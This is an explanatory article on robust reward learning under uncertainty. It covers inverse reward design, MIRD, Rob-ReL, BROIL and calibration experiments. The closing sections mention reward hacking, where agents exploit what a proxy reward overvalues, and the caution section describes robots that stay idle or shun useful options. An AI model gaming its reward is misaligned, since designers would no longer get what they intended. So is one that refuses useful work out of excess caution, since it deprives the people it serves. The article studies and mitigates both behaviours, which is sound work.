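Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the return, each step subtracts 1, and the sampled lava weights are −10, 0 and 10. A three-step route across one lava cell returns −3, 7 or 17, and a five-step route around it always returns 5. A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lava, because the short route averages 7. The cautious planner goes around because it compares the worst returns, which are −3 for the short route and 5 for the long one.

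The worst-case rule can choose badly because its choice depends on where zero is set for each sample. If the planner scores each route by its advantage over the short one, the short route scores 0 under every sample. The long route scores −12 when the lava weight is 10, so the robot picks the short route and drives into the lava. Averaging avoids this problem because moving the zero point shifts every route's average equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average feature totals from the training environment worked best. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because a single sample then needs to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain.

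### Tests in Lavaland

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, with training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that were 5% lava. The measure was the number of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In a second version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

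The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers, and the designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, the cautious robot still avoided lava. When they instead trained a classifier to name the terrain and based the reward on its output, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

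The method substantially outperformed a robot that took the written reward literally. But the maps were small, and the researchers supplied the written rewards themselves. The experiments also did not show that real designers make the kind of mistakes assumed in the likelihood.

### Two sources that disagree

Sometimes a robot has two rewards from different sources, such as one written by a designer and one inferred from behaviour. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) opens with an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. Multiplying the likelihoods from the two sources works badly here because every candidate reward is very improbable according to one source or the other. The result therefore depends on the far tails of two models, at least one of which is wrong.

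Their alternative, multitask inverse reward design or MIRD, draws each candidate reward in three steps:

1. It picks a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of runs, taking each from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent that optimises the second.
3. It treats all the runs as demonstrations by one person and infers a single reward from them.

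Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that each reward drawn this way leads to feature totals between those of the two original rewards. They assume that the true return is a weighted sum of the features, so a robot that optimises any of the drawn rewards does at least as well as it would with the worse of the two originals. If both originals favour some behaviour, such as using soap to wash dishes, every reward that MIRD draws favours it too. This spares the robot needless questions, but MIRD therefore cannot detect a mistake that both originals share.

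Guarding against such mistakes can also stop a robot from doing useful work, as a small kitchen grid shows. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, all irreversibly. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other swaps these weights, and both give pasta 1. Pasta isn't the best option under either source, so with MIRD the robot makes dough, which keeps both cake and toast possible. A broader version, MIRD-IF, allows each weight to come from either source independently. One of the resulting combinations gives cake and toast 0 and pasta 1, so the robot leaves the flour alone to keep pasta possible.

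If one source is right about everything, making dough was sensible and waiting wasted time, but waiting was right if each source is wrong about a different food. In another test, one source wanted only cake and the other only toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that both versions occasionally did nothing, although making dough would have helped satisfy either source.

### The smallest worst-case loss

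These methods need a probability for each reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without one. They start from the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the data, and choose the output x that minimises

max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x),

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the intended reward. When x is a policy, the loss is its regret under r.

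Using regret instead of return matters because the feasible set for an optimal expert always includes the zero reward. Rewards in this framework lie between 0 and 1, so every policy's worst-case return is zero, and a planner that considered only worst-case return would rate all policies equally good. Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward.

Whether a computer can find the best x efficiently depends on the data and the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more a person values one policy than another, which is a simpler task than planning. It accepts comparisons and demonstrations with a known limit on how far they fall short of the best. Each puts a convex constraint on the reward, and the difference between two returns is linear in the reward, so the algorithm can find the largest and smallest possible differences,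 M and m, by convex optimisation. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions, provided that some reward satisfies all the constraints with some margin.

One example is a three-lane road where a simulated person values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. This person's true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the possible difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore estimated the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64.

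The guarantee holds but is weak, because the range includes zero and so doesn't settle which policy the person prefers. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no adequate robust answer. The designer can tell this from the size of the worst-case loss before anyone relies on the estimate, and then has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Three rules and three choices

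The routes in the lava example show how the rules differ. Suppose the unfamiliar cell has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being lava, which gives a reward of −10. The robot can also ask Alice which it is, for a penalty of 1, and then take the better route.

| Choice | Return if harmless | Return if lava | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
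| Drive across | 7 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 8 |
| Go round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ask first | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives across, one that maximises the worst return goes round, and one that minimises the largest regret asks. If the penalty for asking were below 0.8, the robot that maximises the average would ask too. The robot that maximises the worst return is in this sense the most cautious, but it would never ask, however small the penalty, because in its worst case the answer is "lava" and it goes round anyway, with the penalty deducted from its return.

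Averaging is less risky than the table suggests. If lava were worth −100, driving across would average −3, and the robot would ask. The average accounts for rare disasters as long as the distribution gives them realistic probabilities and sizes, but those are the hardest numbers to get right.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer a compromise between the average and the worst case. Their method, BROIL, maximises

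λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst few per cent of rewards),

where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. With the worst 10% in the example, the choice between the two routes depends on whether λ is above 0.89. If it is, the robot drives across.

They applied it to a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a small chance of a very large cost, which grows as the machine ages. Over 2,000 sampled rewards, the policy with λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy with λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest of four machine states and sometimes did so in the two before it. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 had a slightly lower average return but much better protection.

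A second case shows that the cautious behaviour isn't always obvious. A demonstrator crosses a grid on white cells and avoids red ones, but the robot starts in a corner where the quickest way out crosses red. With λ = 0 and plain returns, the robot cut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a long detour crosses many of them. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red completely. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so a penalty on white cells would lower both returns, and only a penalty on red cells could put the robot's return below the demonstrator's.

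### When caution achieves nothing

If every unfamiliar thing might be terrible, an agent's safest plan is often to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues make a similar criticism of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

The remedies all give up some protection. Measuring regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so standing still also incurs a loss. With BROIL's λ, a designer can accept more risk for a vacuum cleaner than for a car. A designer can also narrow the range of possible rewards, for instance by requiring them to be weighted sums of known features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the most important remedy. That fits the example above, as long as the planning rule gives the robot a reason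 to ask.

### Tests in simulated control

BROIL's original algorithm solves a linear program, so it needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. It handled thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but some tasks, such as controlling a simulated walker, have continuous states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derives a version that can train policies in continuous state spaces with unknown dynamics.

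More recent work defines the range of rewards in other ways. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the written one on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. If the written reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that behaviour, a new policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy by at least

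ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the new policy's average written reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. The gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. Suppose G is 2 and χ² is 8. With ρ = 0.8 the formula guarantees a gain of 0.4, but with ρ = 0.6 it allows a loss of 0.4.

The researchers tested the method on several simulators, including the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators from the study by Pan and colleagues. Its worst-case returns were better than those of an earlier method that optimises the written reward and penalises departures from the reference policy, while its true returns stayed competitive. The method's weakness is that it needs a value for ρ, which nobody knows in practice. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, choosing ρ = 0.3 for traffic and ρ = 0.9 for insulin. They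 say there is no principled way to choose it.

A set of possible rewards usually contains many that differ only by potential shaping, so a program searching the set for the worst reward can waste computation moving among equivalent rewards. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping only one reward from each group of equivalents.

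The method improved returns on all eight tasks tested, including five in MuJoCo. In one of the two sets of comparisons, the score rose from 1,583 to 3,288 on HalfCheetah, from 2,677 to 3,577 on a two-legged walker, and from 4,434 to 6,087 for a simulated hand that turns a pen. The baselines were already robust in a technical sense, because training with their penalties is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a certain set of rewards. The results therefore support removing shaping but do not measure the benefit of caution itself.

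A harsher test added random shifts to the training reward, so that running backwards could be rewarded, and then scored the policies on the original reward. With large shifts, the walker scored −188 with the new method and −260 without it. The new method helped, but neither walker behaved as the original reward specified.

### When the intended reward is missing

All these guarantees assume that the intended reward is somewhere in the set. If it isn't, the true outcome may be worse than the worst case the planner guards against, and a plan it rates as safe can lead the robot into lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue can express what Alice wants. More evidence doesn't solve this for a Bayesian method, because a reward that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero after every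 update.

The correlation method had a mild form of this problem. A version restricted to weighted sums of known features performed best when the features were right. When the researchers scored it with features that were not used in training, its performance dropped, while the unrestricted version's performance hardly changed.

Even a set that includes the intended reward can mislead if the probabilities are overconfident. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of inferring a distribution over rewards in 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares each, where the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 squares. For each distribution, they trained one policy to maximise the average return and another to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards. The scores below use the true reward, with 0 for random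 behaviour and 100 for the best possible. The last column gives the share of true rewards that fell inside the method's 90% ranges. This share should be 90%.

| How the distribution was inferred | Score when averaging | Score when guarding against the worst 10% | True rewards inside the 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, near-exact sampling | 75.4 | 75.8 | 89% |
| Their faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 | 90% |
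| AVRIL, an older approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 | 52% |

Caution made little difference when the distributions were well calibrated. With AVRIL's overconfident distribution, averaging did worse than acting at random, and caution recovered part of the loss. The cautious policy still scored far below either policy based on a well-calibrated distribution, so calibration mattered more than the choice between averaging and caution. Nobody could check calibration this way with a real user.

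Bajgar and colleagues also used their distribution to choose which demonstrations to request. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, the program started with one expert flight and chose the states from which the expert should demonstrate ten more steps. Choosing states by expected information, or by the risk of a large regret, worked substantially better than choosing them at random.

Feedback on the agent's own behaviour can also correct a written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) develops a method for this that assumes the written reward overvalues bad behaviour rather than undervaluing good behaviour. The assumption is natural because an agent seeks out whatever its reward overvalues, and people then see it and object. Behaviour that the reward undervalues is harder to catch because the agent avoids it, which gives the designer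 little reason to correct the reward. The method still outperformed other ways of repairing a reward in a grid world where the assumption failed.
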